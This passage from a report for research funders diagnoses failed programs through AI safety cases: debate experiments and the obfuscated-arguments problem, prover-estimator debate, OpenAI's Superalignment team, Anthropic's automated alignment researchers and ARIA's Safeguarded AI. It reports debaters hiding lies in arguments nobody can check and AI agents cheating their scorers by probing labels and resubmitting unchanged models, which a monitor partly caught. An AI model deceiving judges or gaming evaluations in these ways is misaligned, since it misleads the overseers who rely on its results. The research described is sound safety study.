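Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how a team at OpenAI looked for this advantage in the second half of 2019. Language models were too weak to debate, so people debated instead. The questions were short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a wrong one by any means. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

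The first debates were free exchanges of short messages, judged by crowd workers. The team suspected the workers of rushing, so it brought in smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, which made poor judging an unlikely explanation. Over the next year or so, the team changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to exploit them.

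| What the dishonest debater did | How the researchers changed the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered the debate away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and each new round is about one disputed claim |
| Used a phrase with two meanings and switched between them | A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate |
| Made true claims that were misleading taken together | Each round includes the question of which answer the claims support |
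| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Claimed to be 99.99 percent sure when 98 percent was right | Scores reward accurate probabilities instead of wins |

The second exploit shows how specific these problems were. A debater argues that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If the opponent says the displacement doesn't increase, the debater explains that "the iceberg" means only the ice. If the opponent says the water doesn't spill, the debater says "the iceberg" includes the air. Under the new rule, the opponent can ask a copy of the debater as it was at the start of the debate which meaning it had in mind. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient answer.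 People can't be copied, so the researchers devised substitutes, such as a teammate who has seen only the early part of the debate.

These were implementation failures, because the debaters were exploiting loopholes in the game and the claim that lies are hard to defend could still be true despite each one. After each failure, the team checked its explanation by describing the problem precisely, designing a rule to fix it and running more debates. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, which is weaker evidence than a measured rise in the judges' accuracy.

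### A flaw that neither side can find

No change to the rules solved what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest illustration also uses prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 91 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 9, so he claims there is none from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. The honest debater points to 7 and wins. Suppose instead that the number has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,024 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these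 claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

If the honest debater knew where the false claim was, ten rounds of halving would bring the judge to it. Because he doesn't, he has to guess, and he reaches it in one debate out of 1,024 on average. In the rest, the judge examines a true claim, just as the judge would if all 1,024 claims were true.

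Better execution doesn't remove the problem. A more careful judge would still find that the claim she is shown is true, and longer debates would only add more guesses. Greater capability would help the honest debater search for the flaw, but it would also help the dishonest one build a harder argument, and in the proposed training the two have similar abilities. Running a thousand debates on each question would catch the flaw about half the time, but as Barnes and Christiano point out, anyone able to check that many steps could have the debaters write out their whole arguments and check those instead.

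The researchers didn't think the factoring example would defeat debate, since an honest debater could probably persuade a judge that the opponent had chosen a suspiciously hard route. The physics questions worried them more. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong, argues that it supports his answer, and repeats the step until the mistake could be almost anywhere. The researchers thought they could do this for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments didn't look different enough for a judge to spot the dishonest ones. In two honest examples, the researchers had written about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument laid out.

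An expert's knowledge may not help, because experts often know an answer from long experience with similar problems. Turning that knowledge into an argument a layperson could follow takes many steps, and an expert can be sure that such an argument is wrong without seeing where the mistake is.

The evidence is limited because the researchers built these arguments themselves, hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes, and hadn't shown that AI models would learn the trick. But the factoring example alone refutes the general claim, because a debater can easily lie there and nobody can locate the lie. This is a theory failure at the property link. Barnes and Christiano called the original hope "overly optimistic" and concluded that people could trust only arguments that are small enough to check or robust enough to survive several mistakes. They believed that many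 important decisions can't rest on either kind of argument.

### Later experiments left the problem out

When language models became good enough to debate, researchers returned to the more basic question of whether debate helps a weaker judge. In the usual experiment, the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains. Researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

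Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested judges on questions about a text they couldn't see. Hearing a debate raised AI judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 percent and human judges' from 60 to 88 percent. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the text, but results were mixed on the other tasks.

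These results are good news for debate, but they would probably have looked the same whether or not obfuscated arguments are a serious problem. In the hidden-story tasks, the debaters' advantage over the judge is that they have read the text. If one lies about the story, the other can quote the relevant passage, so the flaw is easy to locate. The models also had little opportunity to learn to make obfuscated arguments. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), both studies optimised the debaters' arguments after the models were trained, rather than training the models to win as the 2018 proposal intended.

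Later work has moved closer to the proposal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, alignment researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics, using an AI judge's scores as the reward. When they trained a single model this way, its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training through debate reduced the problem. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only when the judge model was above a certain level of ability. Both studies concern average accuracy on problems with known answers, which a debate method can raise while still failing against an argument built to hide its flaw.

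### The prover-estimator repair

Theorists had meanwhile been working on obfuscation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed games in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, but debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impossible because reasoning that is short for an AI may be far too long once every step is clear to a person.

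*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to examining a small part of a long argument but gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge. Alice gains points when Bob's new estimates contradict his earlier ones, or the human's verdict contradicts his last one, in the direction she predicted. She loses points when she gets the direction wrong.

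In the earlier example of 1,024 claims about factors, suppose Alice now divides the claims into four groups at each round. Bob is sure that her overall claim is false. He knows that exactly one group contains the mistake but not which, so he gives each group a 75 percent chance of being sound. Alice picks a group, says that his figure is too low and divides the group in four again. Bob sets his new figures in the same way, and after five rounds they reach a single claim that he considers 99.9 percent likely to be true. Usually it is true, and Alice gains a thousandth of a point. About once in a thousand debates, the claim is the mistake and she loses nearly a whole point. On average she gains nothing, whereas under the old rules she would have won almost every debate.

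The repair also has a drawback. Suppose Alice is honest, all 1,024 claims are true and her conclusion depends on all of them. A dishonest Bob can insist that one is false and give the same figures. Alice now gains her thousandth of a point every time, but training would need roughly a thousand debates to detect so small an advantage.

The proof therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For a conclusion that needs all of its 1,024 claims, ρ is 1,024, so the conclusion can be certain to be false even when each claim has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong. By contrast, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, the claim that most of them did has a ρ of only 4, however many studies there are. A 1 percent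 chance of being wrong about each favourable study then leaves at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong about the majority.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly, she can earn at least a fixed positive average payoff against any Bob, however powerful. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, needing not much more computing power than she does, who keeps her from gaining more than a negligible amount by lying. This second result doesn't require stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the game rejects them even when they are true, which makes the game less useful but doesn't reward dishonesty.

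The proof makes other assumptions that may not hold in practice. Alice can offer only a few subclaims at a time, because the bound on the computing power Bob needs grows about eightfold with each extra one. The human must be right about the final claim. Training has to produce a Bob who responds well to whatever Alice does, but the proof shows only that such a Bob exists. It constructs him by a procedure that uses the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter.

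The first version of the proof also contained an error, a definition of stability that made the main theorem fail. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected it, and the July 2026 revision has the new definition. Proofs are cheap compared with experiments, but a funder relying on one should pay an independent reviewer to check it.

### An objection and a failed experiment

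In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which announced the method, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found "avoiding" in the paper's title slightly misleading. The 2026 revision keeps the title, though its abstract claims only that the method mitigates the problem.

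Her objection is strong because the stability condition closely resembles an exception she and Christiano made in 2020 for arguments that are right unless they contain many mistakes. The new work shows how to reward honesty in that case and how to avoid rewarding lies in other cases, but it doesn't show that many important questions fall under the exception.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they call the first end-to-end test of the method with language models. The prover and estimator were copies of a small model with about 1 billion parameters, and they also tried models with 3 and 8 billion. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. Training failed, with the estimator's accuracy staying around 60 percent and the prover's average reward near or below zero. In a sample debate, the prover's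 subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50 percent.

The two researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". But the limitations they list suggest otherwise. They used small models on modest hardware, kept the debates shallow and didn't test any arguments designed to hide a flaw. They also trained the estimator directly on the commercial models' verdicts, whereas the protocol has it learn from the game's payoffs. Their abstract describes agents converging on degenerate strategies, but by their measurements the smallest prover hardly changed during training.

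By the standards of a delivery check, this was an implementation failure. The intermediate variable didn't move, but the experiment couldn't test whether the game rewards honesty because the prover couldn't divide a claim into relevant parts. The result does show that applying the method isn't straightforward, and Guan and Hou don't present it as a refutation of the theory. They sensibly plan to make the judge's verdicts reliable and train the estimator until its probabilities are accurate before trying arguments with hidden flaws.

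### A new theory or a rescue?

The prover-estimator game keeps the central idea of the 2018 proposal, that competition between AI systems can reward honesty in front of a weaker judge, but changes the account of when this works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that an honest debater can't always find the lie, and they build a game that doesn't require it to. They also give up part of the original claim by making an exception for fragile arguments, which the 2018 theorem did not have. A rescue of the theory would instead have explained the failure away, for instance by blaming the physics questions or the human debaters.

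The new account makes predictions that the old one didn't. Trained provers should learn to choose stable arguments over unstable ones. Debate should work better on questions that depend on many pieces of evidence than on questions that depend on a long chain of necessary steps. The prover's average payoff should show whether training has succeeded, because it falls below a known threshold when no stable argument is available. It is fair to call this a new and narrower theory, but by Lakatos's criterion it is not yet progressive, because no experiment has confirmed any of its predictions. The only published attempt to train models this way failed too early to test them.

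A funder could test the main prediction without a frontier model. Factoring is a suitable task because researchers can choose numbers whose factors they know but a small model can't find. They could plant one false claim in each dishonest argument, train the same models under the old and new rules, and include some stable honest arguments for comparison. First they would have to show that the models can play the game on numbers small enough to factor. If the models pass that check and provers still gain from dishonesty under the new rules, that would count against the theory, or at least against the assumption that training can find a good estimator.

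### Why the fault was cheap to find

OpenAI discovered the obfuscated-arguments problem with a few researchers, some paid debaters and a book of physics puzzles. If it had waited for models that could debate, a dishonest model's success could have looked like a training fault, and engineers might have spent years trying to fix it. Using people gave debate a favorable test, because they already understood the questions and the aim of the game. When competent people couldn't make honesty win, lack of skill was an unlikely explanation.

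Barnes and colleagues had also decided what would count as failure. They wrote that a good negative result would be a clearly described problem showing why debate can't work, at least for some kinds of question. The team rewarded attempts to break the rules, so the dishonest debaters' successes were useful data. Teams that score only how well their method performs are less likely to find such a problem.

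An earlier warning would have taken even less work to find. Irving and others had pointed out several years before that debate might fail when the best moves are too hard to compute, and the 2018 theorem explicitly assumed unlimited computing power. The human experiments showed that this assumption mattered in practice, because dishonest debaters could exploit it on ordinary physics questions. A reviewer can do the first part of this work in an afternoon by listing every ability that a proposal's proofs grant to the honest side and asking which of them a real system would have.

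## Worked diagnosis: OpenAI's Superalignment team and ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Researchers working on debate ran an experiment that could have shown the idea was wrong. Funders change their minds about many agendas before anyone runs such a test. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI program before awarding the £18 million grant meant to fund it. No experiment prompted either decision, so neither can count as a theory failure, but the reasons for the two decisions were quite different.

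### OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever addressed the problem that motivates debate, which is that people can't reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. They proposed building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then using vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They wanted to solve the core technical problem within four years, by July 2027.

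To align the first such system, the team had three jobs to do:

1. Find a way to train the system on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. AI systems might help people judge other AI systems, as in debate, or a model might generalise well from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't.
2. Validate the trained system by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
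3. Stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the techniques catch the worst of them.

The delivery link depended heavily on compute. OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. It expected many teams to contribute, with the Superalignment team as its main bet in basic research. Others read the pledge as a promise to that team. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) reported that the team would have access to the 20 percent.

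### The compute the team didn't get

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the team's other members, about 25 people. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team received far less than 20 percent through the company's quarterly budget, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets.

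One of the six sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. By the time the team closed, it was due about 4 percent under the even split and about 1 percent under the slowest schedule. The sources' statement that the team never got close to 20 percent therefore doesn't prove much by itself, since two of the three readings would have left it far below that after ten months. The refused requests are better evidence of a shortage. When a funder pledges a total without a schedule, it is almost impossible to show early on that the pledge is going unmet.

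Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. People who have left a company on bad terms may exaggerate, but Leike said much the same in public, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. That disagreement affects whom to blame, but on either account the team got too little compute.

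OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research (*OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit*, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work on making future models safe. They did not deny that the team was short of compute. Only OpenAI has the budgets and usage logs that would show the size of the shortfall.

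The team's first paper, published in December 2023, tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. This work addressed the generalisation part of the first job on the list. It involved no automated researcher and left validation and stress-testing for later. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

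By the standards of a delivery check, this is an implementation failure, and the central experiment never took place. More compute might not have changed that within ten months, because the models of 2023 and 2024 probably couldn't have carried out a research project on their own. The plan had allowed four years. The chip shortage is at most weak evidence against the idea. OpenAI's leaders may have refused the requests because they had good reason to doubt it, but they would also have refused if they wanted the chips for products.

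### The same idea at Anthropic

Fortune (2024) listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI. By 2026, he and Leike were publishing similar work with Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which Anthropic announced in April 2026, agents built on a Claude model worked on the problem from the Superalignment team's first paper.

The researchers scored each method on a scale where 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

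The agents could submit as often as they liked to the program that scored them, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test, and 0.97 is probably too high. Some agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had foreseen, such as working out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, it gained half a point, within the noise. They suspected an "elicitation failure on our part", because they had used only the simplest way of asking the model to choose between two answers. They were therefore attributing the result to a specific flaw in implementation, and they suggested richer ways of scoring the answers that might fix it. Until someone tries those, the poor transfer counts somewhat against the method.

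In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They picked ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents tried to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

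The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They averaged these scores across benchmarks so that a method got zero overall if it failed to improve on any one of them. They discarded methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the misbehaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

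For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The setup favored the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

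Anthropic was less careful in its own summary, which compares the 85 percent of the gap that the agents closed on deception with the human researchers' 20 percent. The 20 percent is the average for six people's ideas. The summary also says the agents' best method was 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which means that proposal closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

The closest match to the 2023 plan is a smaller experiment in the same study, where a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the safety gap, against 72 percent for the released model. But the weaker and stronger models are nearly equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on the capability index the study used. Sonnet 5 was also optimising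 for the audit that produced the 65 percent figure, while the released model's training presumably had to deal with much more than ten failures.

| What the 2023 plan called for | The Superalignment team's first paper | Anthropic's two 2026 studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that do alignment research | Not attempted | Achieved where a benchmark can score the result |
| Training on tasks people can't evaluate | A test of weak models teaching strong ones | A large gain on small models, no clear gain on a production model |
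| Evidence that the automated researcher is itself aligned | Not attempted | A monitor that looked for cheating |
| Stress tests on deliberately misaligned models | Not attempted | Suggested for future work |
| Supervision of systems much smarter than the supervisor | Studied by analogy | One model aligning another of almost equal ability |

So Anthropic has tested the easier half of the idea. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks because success on them can be measured, unlike success on problems such as scalable oversight. They cite Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that an automated researcher can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks because flawed human judgment lets its errors through. The plan's first job was to find a training signal for those tasks. The qualifier "Well-characterized" in the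 study's title is therefore important, but it is missing from the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner.

The evidence that the automated researcher can be trusted is also thin. The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to hide what they did. The monitor may therefore miss more careful cheating, which the 2023 plan was mostly about.

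Anthropic's agents use models that didn't exist when OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, so the team might have made less progress even if OpenAI had delivered every chip. Anthropic's results therefore can't establish that the idea was sound and OpenAI implemented it badly. They differ in this way from the results of the second employer in the Kenyan contract-teacher trial, where both employers ran their programs at the same time. Anthropic's results do show that it was wrong to take the team's closure as evidence against automated alignment research.

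OpenAI hasn't given up on automated research in general. It says it is making strong progress towards building, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions with less human supervision (Fortune, 2026). Some people hope such a system would find new ways to align AI, but many safety experts fear AI systems building their own successors.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

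Safeguarded AI started from the idea that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose an operator wants AI to help balance an electricity grid. People write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. A powerful AI system, kept in a secure facility, designs a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program then checks the proof. Nobody needs to trust the AI, because a faulty proof won't pass, but a mistake in the model or the specification would make the guarantee worthless.

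ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) calls the AI in this arrangement a "gatekeeper", which keeps other AI systems within agreed limits for a particular use. David Dalrymple, the program's first director, set out the original thesis in early 2024, and ARIA backed it with £59 million. One part of the program would build the mathematical tools, a second would develop the machine learning to use them, and a third would apply both to real systems.

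ARIA's approach had a precedent in HACMS, a program run by the American defence research agency DARPA. HACMS put software with mathematical proofs of correctness into real vehicles, including a helicopter, and the software held up against teams of hired attackers. But the effort needed for the proofs grew steeply with the size of the system. ARIA made the bold claim that AI could make such proofs practical for things like power grids. The finished applications, due at the end of 2027, would have been the first proper test of that claim.

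### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase

In June 2025 ARIA invited proposals for the machine-learning work in *Safeguarded AI* (2025), which offered £18 million to a single organisation for two years from the start of 2026. The deadline was 1 October 2025. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals when it abandoned the selection close to the deadline. It explained why on 28 November.

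In that explanation, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected many of the capabilities the grant was meant to produce "to come online soon by default". When he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no winner, the chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

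Dalrymple had become more confident that someone would build the capabilities and no longer thought ARIA needed to pay for them, so this wasn't a theory failure. It wasn't an implementation failure either, because the work hadn't started.

An invented example shows how an activity can become more likely to succeed but less worth funding. Suppose that when ARIA planned the grant, the capability had a 50 percent chance of existing by the end of 2027 with the money and a 10 percent chance without it. The grant would add 40 percentage points, at £450,000 a point. If faster progress raises those chances to 90 and 85 percent, the grant adds only 5 points, at £3.6 million each. The contrast between funding and not funding has shrunk, as it did for the clinic whose comparison patients were already getting similar help from their family doctors.

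*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) states ARIA's own requirement that a program seek something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". The call for proposals applied the same test to applicants, who had to measure a baseline for each of their goals with off-the-shelf tools and predict how much of their progress would come from general improvements in AI. Other funders could easily copy both requirements. The requirements would be even more useful if the funder published the predictions, because outsiders could then see which capabilities arrived without the grant.

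This argument doesn't account for the kind of institution ARIA wanted to fund. The call ruled out for-profit companies because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. ARIA wanted a non-profit with a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity, and it described the work as an alternative route to safe and transformative AI. The capabilities that Dalrymple expected "by default" would come largely from the kind of company the call excluded. General progress may well supply the technology ARIA wanted, but it won't produce the institution. ARIA could reasonably decide that the institution alone wasn't worth £18 million, but it didn't discuss this in its explanation.

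The evidence for the forecast was also indirect. ARIA cited measurements of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, which provide little evidence of whether a model can prove that a controller keeps a grid stable. The forecast may still be right. By May 2026, the program could cite a model that had rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit, which might have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

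### A consensus ARIA no longer expected

Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the program and took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says that the £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. She gives two reasons for the change: the speed of AI progress and the lower chance of timely international agreement on using a gatekeeper. The original plan aimed to reduce the risks of advanced AI by persuading the world to deploy powerful systems only with a gatekeeper. Without that agreement, a gatekeeper might make one power grid safer while developers elsewhere released powerful systems without one.

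This is a failed assumption about the program's surroundings, meaning the conditions that the program needs but its staff can't control, like the jobs that had to exist for Weiss's trainees. The truth of an assumption like "weight loss protects the heart" doesn't change during a program, but an assumption about the surroundings can be reasonable when the funder signs the contract and wrong two years later. Better delivery won't fix it, and its failure doesn't show that the method doesn't work or that the funder was foolish to begin.

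The agreement belongs to the adoption link of the causal chain. Suchman's critics might call its loss a theory failure, but most readers would take that to mean that gatekeepers can't provide the guarantee, which nobody has established. It is clearer to say which assumption failed and when.

According to Ammann, however, the original thesis expected the program to build the consensus itself, by demonstrating gatekeepers in critical industries. ARIA therefore gave up on one of its intended results before running the demonstrations that were supposed to produce it. ARIA's defence probably rests on the word "timely". If AI is advancing faster than planned, demonstrations at the end of 2027 may come too late to influence anyone, in which case both reasons are about speed.

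The program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, cites another failed assumption to explain why ARIA also dropped its planned call for applications in physical infrastructure. It says faster progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not be openly available. If anyone can reach a dangerous model through an ordinary chat service, a safer channel beside it offers less protection. But "falsified" is too strong, because the speed of progress doesn't determine whether companies release models openly. That depends on decisions by companies and governments, and the page presents no evidence about those.

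Nearly all of this comes from ARIA, which has an interest in describing a cancelled grant as good judgment. Its account is mostly plausible, and it deserves credit for admitting that the money was no longer needed, since funders find it easier to spend a budget than to explain why they didn't. But ARIA has added explanations over time. In the November interview, the explanation was the speed of AI progress, and the web page and the new thesis later added open availability and the lost consensus. ARIA's small team could have been working through the consequences of one surprise, or it could have found these reasons after the decision.

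A rival explanation is that the applicants were weak. The winner had to be a UK non-profit with world-class cybersecurity and promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, and not many groups could have met those requirements in a few months. If Dalrymple expected no winner partly for that reason, some of the fault lay in the design of the call, which is closer to an implementation failure. An outside reviewer should start with the teams that ARIA paid to write proposals, since they are best placed to say. The reviewer should also ask whether anyone at ARIA recorded an estimate of the chance of international agreement in both 2024 and 2026, because without both figures it's hard to know how much the judgment changed.

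Work on the mathematical tools continues under the same contracts, but the applications are now mainly in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* dates a new call from 4 September 2026. The call pays teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then attacks the software. Software can show results sooner than a power grid, and a company can use a verified program without waiting for an international agreement.

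The new plan also makes assumptions about conditions outside the program. Ammann lists as an open question whether the program should assume that frontier models "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". ARIA can check this assumption against each new generation of models if it decides beforehand what would count as unsteerable.

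## Decide whether to continue, repair, redirect or stop

A diagnosis is worth paying for only if it could change what the funder does next. Each possible finding has a default action, but that action may cost more than it is worth.

| Diagnosis | Default action | What to settle before paying |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure | Rerun with a named repair | Why the repair should fix the defect, and the level of delivery at which a second failure will count against the idea |
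| Theory failure | Revise the broken link, or stop and keep what is reusable | Something the revised theory predicts that the old one didn't |
| Measurement failure | Buy a better measure | The smallest effect that matters, and whether the new measure can detect it |
| Changed surroundings | Redirect | Which assumption changed, and whether the new plan rests on one just as fragile |
| Undetermined | Fund a small discriminating test | What the funder will do after each possible result |

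Some of a program's work is usually still useful after its theory fails. Google DeepMind kept sparse autoencoders as a tool after it cut back research on them, and debate researchers kept the idea of competing AI systems when they replaced the rules. A team that is closing down may need a few months' pay to write up its negative results and tidy its code, which costs little compared with paying another team for a year to rediscover the same fault.

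Measurement failure can be the cheapest kind to fix because the program may not have to run again. If the obesity clinic's scales were faulty, staff can weigh the same patients on better ones, provided they can still find the comparison group.

A funder redirecting a program can easily overlook that its existing people and contracts suited the old aim. If few of them suit the new one, it is better to stop and let other teams compete for the money. A funder should skip a test to distinguish theory failure from implementation failure if the result wouldn't change its decision.

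### Why implementation failure alone doesn't justify a rerun

Bad implementation may explain why a program failed, but it doesn't make the theory behind it any more likely to be right than it was at the start. In the earlier worked example, the theory's chance of being right stayed at 0.40 after the badly implemented program failed. Whether to try again depends on the cost, the value of success and the chance of doing better next time.

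Suppose success is worth 100, a rerun costs 20 in the same units, and a specific repair gives the rerun a 0.90 chance of adequate implementation. If the theory is right, the rerun succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.725. If the theory is wrong, it succeeds only by luck, with probability 0.05. After a badly implemented failure, the theory has a 0.40 chance of being right, so the rerun's chance of success is 0.40 × 0.725 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.32. The rerun returns 32 on average, for an expected net gain of 12.

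| What the funder knows about the failure | Chance the theory is right | Chance the rerun succeeds | Average gain from a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.29 | 0.24 | 4.4 |
| Implementation was adequate | 0.12 | 0.13 | −6.7 |
| Implementation was inadequate | 0.40 | 0.32 | 12.0 |

Here the implementation failure favours a rerun, but only because of the other figures. Without the repair, the rerun has the same 0.50 chance of adequate implementation as the original program, so its chance of success drops to 0.20 and the funder pays 20 for an expected return of 20. If the theory had only a 0.10 chance of being right at the start, even a repaired rerun would lose about 8 on average.

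The funder could also spend the 20 on another grant. If the best alternative returns 1.7 for every unit spent, the 20 would return 34, compared with 32 from the rerun. Money already spent matters only if it left behind equipment or trained staff that make the rerun cheaper.

### What an audit of implementation is worth

In the worked example, 325 of the 800 failed programs (about 41 percent) had adequate implementation. A funder who knows only that a program failed should rerun it, for an average gain of 4.4. If a perfect audit showed whether implementation had been adequate, the funder would rerun only the other 59 percent of programs, for an average gain of 0.59 × 12 = 7.1. The audit is therefore worth 7.1 − 4.4 = 2.7, because it saves the funder from losing 6.7 in 41 percent of cases. The funder should buy it if it costs less than 2.7.

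The answer is sensitive to the cost of the rerun.

| Cost of rerun | Best choice without an audit, and its average gain | Average gain with a perfect audit | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rerun, 14.4 | 14.4 | 0 |
| 20 | Rerun, 4.4 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| 25 | Stop, 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 30 | Stop, 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 35 | Stop, 0 | 0 | 0 |

An audit is most valuable when the funder is nearly undecided about a rerun. If the rerun is very cheap, the funder should go ahead whatever the audit finds. If it costs 35, the rerun isn't justified even if the audit finds that the program was badly implemented, which is the most favourable result.

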